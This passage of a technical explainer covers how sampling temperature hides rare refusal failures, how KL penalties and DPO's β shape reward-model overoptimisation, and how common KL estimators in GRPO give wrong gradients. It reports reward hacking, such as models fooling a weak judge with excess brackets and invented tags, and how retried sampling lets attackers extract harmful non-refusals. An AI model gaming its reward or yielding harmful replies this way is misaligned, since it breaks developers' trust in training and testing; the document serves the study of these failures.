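A 5% failure rate therefore becomes 64% over 20 samples. Testing at a low temperature can hide this risk completely. In the one-token model, a 5% failure rate at *T* = 1 corresponds to a margin of 2.94, which gives these rates at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Failure rate per sample | At least one failure in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00004% | 0.0008% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 5.4% |
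| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 98.4% |

A developer who tested this request thousands of times at *T* = 0.2 would almost certainly see no failures, and could then release the model at *T* = 1. Even at *T* = 1, a test with too few samples can miss the failures. Twenty samples would all be safe 36% of the time, and the developer would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Howard and colleagues observed this gap in real models. They sampled ten replies to each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. At *T* = 1, between 3% and 17% of these prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal, depending on the model. At *T* = 2, the range was 14.5% to 38.2%. Not all of the non-refusals were harmful, and some came from benign prompts that the model should have answered.

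The formula applies to the failure rate of a particular request, so using a benchmark average can be misleading. If every request fails 5% of the time, 64% of requests will fail at least once in 20 tries. If 5% of requests always fail and the rest never do, the figure stays at 5%. Qwen2.5-7B was between these extremes. At *T* = 1, it gave a coherent non-refusal in 4.3% of its replies to harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had failed at that rate, 36% would have failed at least once in ten tries, but the measured figure, on nearly the same prompts, was 17%.

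Concentrated failures help an attacker who can keep retrying the weakest prompts. In 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of 20 replies fully complied. Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts for these combinations. Twenty replies are too few to reveal rarer failures among the other combinations.

Larsen recommends taking a majority vote over several replies for high-stakes decisions. This makes a benchmark label more repeatable but hides occasional dangerous answers, because a request that gets four refusals and one dangerous answer counts as a refusal.

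#### Keeping greedy refusals

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which reduces the risk from repeated samples while keeping output varied. The software generates the opening of the greedy reply. If the opening looks like a refusal, the user gets the greedy reply. Otherwise, the software discards the opening and samples normally. At *T* = 2, this method reduced the share of greedily refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

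This is real control over rare failures, but it also reduces how often the model answers benign prompts. In the one-token model, the gate makes the model refuse every time when *m* = +2, but it doesn't help with the benign request with *m* = −1, which the model still refuses 38% of the time at *T* = 2. If greedy decoding mistakenly refuses a request, the gate makes the model refuse it every time. Compared with ordinary sampling at *T* = 2, the gate raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points and lowered the answer rate on benign prompts by 0.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

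#### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

A deployed model may receive millions of requests, so developers also need to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each test request's probability of producing a harmful output, even if no sampled reply contains one. It then extrapolates from the riskiest test requests to the riskiest requests in a much larger deployment.

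The method assumes that −log *p*, where *p* is the failure probability of the riskiest request, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if *p* is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest request in 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest in 1,000, then −log *p* has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

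When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from 90,000 requests using only 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method can still give false reassurance, because it underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time in a wider set of tests. It relies on the ten riskiest test requests and assumes real users' requests resemble the test set. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful replies. A forecast holds only for the temperature at which the developer measured the probabilities.

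*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) makes direct sampling more efficient. Its method periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in a rare failure, using the model's internal activity as a guide, and estimates the probability of that failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a search that merely finds a failure does not provide such an estimate. That paper studies rare outputs under deterministic decoding, where all the randomness comes from the input. Setting the temperature to zero thus removes one source of rare failures, but an unusual request can still cause one.

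### Models that fix or ignore the temperature

Many reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they reply, do not let developers change the temperature. Xie and colleagues had to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at the default of 1 because the interface did not let them change it. GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and supports only the default of 1, according to an error message that a developer quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum.

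A developer who gets an error message at least knows that the setting is unavailable. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 5, it warns that the request will still succeed but the setting will have no effect. A developer could set the temperature to zero to make refusals more consistent, receive normal replies and never realize that the setting did nothing. Developers could detect this by sending the same prompt many times at a low and a high setting, because the replies would vary equally at both.

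Fixing the temperature prevents developers from testing at one value and deploying at another. But if the fixed value is 1, every test reply is a random draw, and a single pass through a benchmark can easily miss rare failures.

Google's Gemini 3 models still accept a temperature setting, but it can have unexpected side effects. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested them on writing code for 3D models. On Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, quality was indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. At zero, the final outputs were nearly identical across seeds, but the reasoning before them still varied. The reasoning also became much longer on the cheaper models at zero, and Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per text-based task.

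## The KL coefficient in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The KL coefficient, β, determines how heavily training penalises the model for drifting from the reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Developers add this penalty because the reward model is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from. The coefficient acts during training, so its effect becomes part of the model's weights, whereas a developer can change the temperature from one request to the next.

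### The objective and its solution

For a prompt *x*, let π_ref(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the reference model gives reply *y*, π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the trained model gives it, and *r*(*x*, *y*) its proxy reward. Training tries to maximise

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own replies, and the reward is averaged over the same replies. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-regularized objective to optimal control theory and dates its use with language models back to 2019.

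The best possible π has a simple formula. Define

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective gives, for each prompt,

*J*(π) = β log *Z*(*x*) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore

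π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on its proxy reward, and β sets how strongly the reward affects that factor. Once the developer has chosen a reference model and a reward model, choosing β only selects one model from a one-parameter family. A very large β gives the reference model, and a β near zero gives a model that almost always produces the highest-scoring reply. Changing β does not affect how the reward model ranks replies.

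Each model in this family has the highest expected proxy reward possible at its KL, since any model with a higher expected proxy reward at the same KL would also have a higher *J*. The family is therefore the frontier for proxy reward against KL, but not necessarily for gold reward, the score that represents what people want.

### A prompt with three replies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. One is dull, one is good, and one exploits an error in the reward model.

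| Reply | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The formula gives these results at three values of β:

| β | Dull / good / exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 / 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
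| 0.5 | 0.21 / 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.34 / 0.64 | 1.63 | −0.30 | 2.68 |

Lowering β at first moves probability mainly from the dull reply to the good one. The exploit starts out rare, but its factor exp(2/β) grows fastest, so it eventually takes most of the probability. Proxy reward rises throughout, while gold reward peaks at about 0.50, near β = 0.63, and then falls below its starting value.

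Tuning β can find that peak but can't raise it. A model trained on the gold reward would get a gold reward of about 0.85 at 0.69 nats, compared with 0.47 for the model trained on the proxy. The curve traced by varying β is therefore well below the achievable frontier for gold reward. If training reaches its optimum, only a different reward model or reference model can raise the curve.

### Effects on refusal

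The same formula shows when a lower β improves discrimination between harmful and benign requests. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a reply refuses, and refusing earns Δ more than answering. Then

log-odds of refusing after training = log-odds before + Δ/β

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives a version of this for image generators that receive a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise. Training raises the log-odds of success by 1/β, but the model still can't produce an image that the base model could never produce.

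A reference model might refuse 80% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, which gives a *d'* of 2.12. In this example, β is 1 and, for simplicity, all requests of the same kind have the same chance of refusal. If the reward model favours refusal by one point on every request, the trained model refuses 92% of harmful requests and 23% of benign ones. Its *d'* is 2.11, so almost only the criterion has moved. If the reward model instead favours refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones, by one point each, the rates become 92% and 4%, and *d'* rises to 3.14. Lowering β amplifies whichever effect the reward model produces.

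### Changing β after training

If every β gives a member of one family, a developer should be able to compute the others from a single trained model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that this is so for ideal models. The optimum for β/λ is

π_ref × (π_β/π_ref)^λ

rescaled to add up to 1, where π_β is the optimum for β. In the example with three replies, λ = 2 turns the row for β = 1 into the row for β = 0.5 exactly.

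Real replies have many tokens, so the method uses an approximation. At each step it combines the two models' logits as λ × (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits), then samples as usual. This doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

The team tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with β = 0.1, used the method to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained new models at those values. Another language model judged the summaries for 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, even when β was far below 0.1. In both sets, a β lower than 0.1 worked better than the original.

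The results support the idea of a one-parameter family, at least for average quality as the judge rated it, but they also show its limits. In one example, a chat model explained how to make a fake credit card at λ = 0, advised against it at λ = 1 and became incoherent at λ = 10. In another test, where the reward depended only on a summary's length, stronger optimisation produced more summaries of the right length but lowered overall quality.

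### The overoptimisation experiment

Testing whether gold reward rises and then falls in real training, as it does in the three-reply example, is expensive with human judges because it takes very many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

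For reinforcement learning, gold reward followed the law

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *R* is the gain in gold reward. Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Gold reward peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level at *d* = exp(α/β), which is 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL, if the law holds that far.

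The quality of the reward model determined the height of the curve. Larger proxies had a smaller fitted β, which delays and raises the peak, while α stayed nearly constant. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the best KL budget as a function of the number of comparisons. A KL coefficient tuned for one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

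#### The penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while using a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, much as if the developer had stopped an unpenalised run early. Penalised runs earned more proxy reward at a given KL, but not measurably more gold reward.

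The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. But gold reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward came from errors in the reward model.

A developer who raises the KL coefficient after noticing such errors may well get a better model. On this evidence, though, an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run would have been just as good by gold reward. Concluding that the penalty had made the reward model harder to exploit would be illusory control. The penalty can still be convenient, because a penalised run settles by itself and the developer doesn't have to stop it at the right moment. Either way, the developer needs an independent measure of quality to know where the run should stop.

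Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the other numerical choices in training. They mostly used default values for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO limits how far the model moves from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. The gold standard was also a model, so the experiment can't capture cases where human labels don't reflect what people want.

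#### Comparing methods by KL

The same paper warns against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* replies and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This gives a KL of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar gain.

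KL measures how much the output distribution changed, whether or not the change matters. A model could drift far in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, such as by preferring certain synonyms, while a small, targeted change could alter its behaviour substantially and add little KL. A new method that earns more gold reward per nat than PPO therefore does not necessarily exploit the reward model less.

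### Large errors at a small KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed across the reference model's replies, some models earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, with true utility no higher than the reference model's. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

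For example, if the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*², errors above 1,000 occur in one reply per million. A model that produced such replies 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would gain roughly 10 points or more of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original model. Producing errors above a million in one reply per 100,000 would gain as much, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. In both cases, nearly all its replies would be unchanged, and so would their quality.

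Such models exist under these assumptions, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they consider it more likely that KL and proxy reward would both grow large. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched one of the two for token sequences with unusually high scores. A chat model that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

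In theory, overoptimisation never sets in if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit. True utility then grows without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. Independence is the most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt it. They conclude that KL regularisation alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked. A low KL is therefore weak evidence that a model has not exploited its reward model.

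### Later tests of the reward-KL curve

Two algorithms that solve the same objective should trace the same curve of proxy reward against KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with the paper's own algorithm, KLQ, which handles the penalty differently. Both algorithms were used to train 1-billion-parameter models to summarise posts and hold short conversations, over a range of KL coefficients. The two curves nearly coincided, and most of the remaining differences looked like noise. But the experiment had no gold reward, so it supports a fixed frontier only for the proxy.

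#### Resetting the reference model

The strongest evidence against a fixed frontier for gold reward comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One of the methods they tested replaces the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, typically every 200 training steps. In theory, this achieves nothing that a lower KL coefficient could not. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(*r*/β), so after *k* rounds the optimum is

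π ∝ π_ref · exp(*k* · *r*/β)

which is the ordinary optimum for a coefficient of β/*k*.

In practice, the resets made a large difference. The team trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold standard scored each model's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
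|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, the resets beat every fixed coefficient tried. They also beat a schedule that divided the coefficient by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third and so on, which should have had the same optimum as the resets in each round. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and a run with a suitably lower coefficient had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

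The outcome of real training therefore depends on the path training takes, as well as on the reference model and the proxy reward. The schedule itself did better than a constant coefficient, so the timing of the penalty may matter too. Resets require many more training steps. They resemble PPO's method of keeping the model close to a recent version of itself, which also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than a penalty tied to the starting model.

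#### Regularising the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to flatness. They argue that a policy that exploits the reward model often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in its weights would greatly lower the proxy reward. Training longer within each round seems to lead the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. Gradient regularisation steers the policy towards such regions directly by penalising the size of the gradient, with no KL penalty.

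The table compares it with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The first three rows give win rates on general instructions, as judged by another model, and the rest give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and reward | Model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
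| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row, but its margins over the KL penalty are uncertain because the team tried only two KL coefficients for the largest model on the instructions task and did not tune the coefficient for mathematics. They also compared the resets with a schedule, but did not do the same for gradient regularisation.

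The rows for instructions conflict with the early-stopping account. All of those runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training, and the penalised runs still did better than the unpenalised ones. One possible reason is that Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler method than PPO that lacks its built-in restraint, so an explicit penalty helped more. The early-stopping result may therefore hold for PPO with good settings but not for reinforcement learning in general.

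In the mathematics experiments, the value of a penalty depended on how easily the model could exploit the reward. When a weak model judged the answers, models trained without the penalty learned to fool it with excess brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy collapsed. When fixed rules checked the answers, the penalty did not help and made the smaller model worse. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

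#### Controlling direction as well as distance

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also tested a range of KL coefficients with Pythia 1B on the summarisation task. Higher coefficients kept the KL lower, as intended. SignCert-PO reached the highest peak gold reward at a moderate KL by suppressing updates where the reward model seemed unreliable. The paper argues that the KL penalty controls only how far the model moves, whereas SignCert-PO also controls the direction.

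*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument. The KL penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do, but the model still maximises that proxy within a smaller region, whereas correcting the reward addresses the cause.

These experiments used small models. Separately, the penalty in the code may not produce exactly the gradient that the objective implies, which is another source of error.

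### β in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies without a separate reinforcement learning stage. It uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Since *r* = β log(π/π_ref) + β log *Z*, the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt depends only on the models' probabilities, and *Z* cancels. DPO inserts this difference into the usual formula for predicting preferences and minimises

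−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π_ref(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π_ref(*y*⁻))])

where *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ the other one. In theory, a lower β again lets the model drift further.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs consistently in DPO and two related methods, across models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a range of KL budgets.

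The closest recent counterpart to the original gold-reward experiment also uses DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, with smaller models as proxy judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. One experiment tested five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002. The smallest value produced the best stories according to the gold judge, with a peak Elo rating of 1,122, compared with 357 for the largest. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, are calculated from pairwise contests.

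This doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe. Gold reward was highest at the smallest β tested, so the sweep probably covered only the rising part of the curve. Raychev and colleagues say that their smoothed KL figures can't establish a precise frontier or a safe limit. The experiment therefore doesn't replicate the early-stopping result at scale.

Other sweeps show that the best β depends on the outcome measured:

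- *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) raised PPO's coefficient from 0 to 0.1 on programming problems, and the success rate within five attempts rose from 13.0% to 15.1%. On conversations, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the reward score from 0.718 to 0.629. DPO's results varied much less.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) lowered DPO's β from 0.20 to 0.05. Confident false answers rose from 1,595 to 1,701 among 22,267 queries, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy slightly less well.

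In practice, a lower β may not always let the model drift further from the reference, because β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss. When the model has barely moved from the reference, a larger β produces a larger gradient, so a short training run could move the model further than it would with a smaller β. In that case, a developer who relied on the usual description of β as an anchor would adjust β in the wrong direction.

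### Equal gold reward, different models

Even if a penalty leaves the gold reward curve unchanged, as in the early-stopping result, it can still change the model, because two models with the same average gold reward can behave differently. Penalised runs earn more proxy reward than unpenalised runs at the same KL, so the two must produce different replies.

Two models with similar average rewards can also differ in ways that matter for safety. In the three-reply example, β = 1 and β = 0.5 give almost the same gold reward, 0.46 and 0.47, but the probability of the exploit is 5% at β = 1 and 16% at β = 0.5. If the exploit stood for dangerous advice, few developers would consider the two models equally good.

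Real models show similar differences. KLQ and PPO had nearly identical curves of reward against KL, but when Brown and colleagues used another model to compare their replies, it preferred KLQ at every coefficient tested on both tasks. With only 32 prompts per task, the margins were uncertain. Raychev and colleagues found that one of their models began 94% of its stories with the same line at the point where the gold judge rated it highest. The rating did not reflect this loss of variety. A second judge, given 80 pairs of stories, did not clearly confirm the ranking behind the paper's main result.

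The reply is therefore right that two models with equal reward may not be equivalent, but it doesn't show that the penalised model is better. When proxy reward is higher at the same gold reward, more of the proxy score comes from the reward model's errors. That could make a penalised model worse on unfamiliar prompts, where those errors may do more harm. It could also make no difference, or the penalty could preserve useful behaviour that neither reward measures. Gao and colleagues did not test how their penalised and unpenalised models generalised. That would require comparing checkpoints with the same KL and gold reward on new kinds of prompts, using a second reward model and counting rare failures.

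## Reward weights and penalties that do not act as written

The previous section assumed that training follows the gradient of its stated objective, the direction of change in the model's parameters that improves the objective fastest. In practice, training software estimates this gradient from sampled replies, and a coefficient only multiplies whatever the software computes. Some common implementations of the KL penalty compute the gradient of a different quantity, or a gradient that averages to zero. A popular way of combining rewards also rescales them, so training does not apply the reward weights the developer set.

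### The missing half of the KL gradient

Let *k*(*y*) be an estimate of the KL divergence from one sampled reply *y*, so that the average of *k* over the model's replies is the divergence itself. A change in the model's weights affects this average in two ways. It changes *k* for each reply, and it changes how often the model gives each reply:

∇KL = E[∇*k*(*y*)] + E[*k*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Suppose a developer adds β · *k*(*y*) to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, and lets the software differentiate it. The software treats the sampled replies as fixed data, so it computes only the first term.

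The simplest estimator, k1, is the plain log-ratio log(π/π_ref). The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log π(*y*), and its average is

Σ π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = Σ ∇π(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The reference model has dropped out of the calculation, so this penalty cannot pull the trained model towards it. Raising β only adds noise.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work through this case and two others. The estimator k3 adds a term to k1 that averages zero and usually makes the estimate less noisy:

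k3 = log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1

Its average gradient is −Σ π_ref(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), which is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The third estimator, k2, is half the square of the log-ratio.

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Zero |
| k3 | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | That of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| k2 | A different quantity, close to the KL when the models are similar | That of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |

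*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results. The two estimators with the right value have the wrong gradient, so the KL in a training log can be accurate while the penalty does nothing to limit it. Tang and Munos point out that k3 regularises only by accident. Multiplying its extra term by any number would leave the average value unchanged but scale the strength of the penalty by that number.

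### How much the opposite divergence matters

With the opposite divergence as the penalty, the optimum changes from π_ref · exp(*r*/β), rescaled, to

π(*y*) = β · π_ref(*y*) / (*c* − *r*(*y*))

where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the earlier prompt with a dull reply, a good one and one that exploits the reward model.

| β | Intended penalty: dull / good / exploit | Opposite penalty: dull / good / exploit |
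|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 / 0.33 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.33 / 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.28 / 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 / 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.68 |

The choice of penalty makes almost no difference at β = 5, but at β = 1 the model produces the exploit seven times as often under the opposite penalty. That penalty averages over the reference model's replies, so it mainly penalises the model for dropping replies that the reference model gives often. It barely penalises the model for making a rare reply common, even though a developer worried about reward exploitation wants to prevent that change.

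Most software penalises each token of a reply separately. Even with the right estimator, this gives only part of the gradient for the whole reply, because it ignores how each token affects the ones that follow. Suppose both models are equally likely to open with "Sure" but assign very different probabilities to what comes next. A token-level penalty does not discourage "Sure", whereas the full gradient would make that opening less likely. With k3, the contexts come from the trained model but the divergence within each context is measured in the opposite direction, so the penalty doesn't match any divergence between whole replies.

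### What the wrong gradients did in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the divergence from the reference grew, as expected from random drift. With k3 it shrank, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, k3 converged to the optimum for the divergence in the opposite direction.

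They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Training with k1 in the loss needed the most KL for a given reward, whatever the coefficient. The k3 version and the correct gradient achieved similar rewards for a given KL, probably because the model stayed close to the reference. In a separate test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter one. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress. The gradient for whole replies worked better than either.

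A developer can also put the estimate in the reward by subtracting β · *k*(*y*), treated as a constant, from each reply's score. The software then computes the second term of the gradient instead of the first. For k1 the second term is the whole gradient, so k1 works as intended in the reward but not at all in the loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO traditionally puts the penalty in the reward. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) made it common to put k3 in the loss.

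In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics using all four combinations, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | As intended | Stable, best final scores |
| k3 in the loss | Opposite divergence, token by token | Stable, lower final scores |
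| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some coefficients |
| k3 in the reward | Intended gradient minus that of the opposite divergence | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |

With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β. Qwen's stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty. A developer who varied β in this setup would see the results change and might conclude that the penalty was too strong, even though it had never constrained the model.

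A likely reason k3 fails in the reward is that its penalty is heaviest on tokens that the reference model favours, which makes the trained model even less likely to produce them. If the reference model is ten times as likely as the trained model to produce a token, k3 is 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7. If it is a tenth as likely, k3 is 0.1 − 1 + 2.3 = 1.4. k1 gives a bonus of 2.3 in the first case and a penalty of 2.3 in the second.

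At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward beat putting k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, in relative terms, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Some of this advantage could come from a weaker constraint, since equal coefficients do not mean equally strong penalties and both configurations did better with a lower β. Shah and colleagues ran a more convincing test by putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both halves of the gradient. This also beat k3 in the loss alone.

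Correcting the gradient makes β control the strength of the penalty, but it doesn't make the penalty useful. On a code-reasoning task with automatically checked answers, training without any penalty worked best. A penalty did help in experiments where the replies came from older versions of the model, which large training runs often use to save time. There, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised otherwise unstable training, although neither gives the exact gradient in that setting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2 also becomes biased on such replies, though usually less than the others. It proposes an estimator with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

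### Rewards that GRPO rescales

GRPO also changes the meaning of reward weights. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and the software turns each reply's reward *r*ⱼ into an advantage:

*A*ⱼ = (*r*ⱼ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages. In the KL-regularised objective, multiplying the rewards by ten is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient by ten, but in GRPO with the KL penalty in the loss, it has no effect. A developer who scaled down all rewards to make training more cautious would therefore change nothing. Two replies with rewards of 0.50 and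 0.51 also get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most software adds to the standard deviation.

Multiple rewards are usually added together before normalising. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first reply earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1) and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second reply earns both, the totals are (0, 2) but the advantages are the same. Training therefore pushes no harder towards a reply that meets both goals than towards one that meets only one.

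The balance between rewards is a separate problem. Suppose a model writes four replies that score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for helpfulness and 1, 0, 1 and 0 for safety, and each reply's total reward is its helpfulness score plus *w* times its safety score.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 2 | Total, *w* = 4 | GRPO advantage, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −1.05 |
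| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.63 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 10 | +0.63 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | +1.05 |

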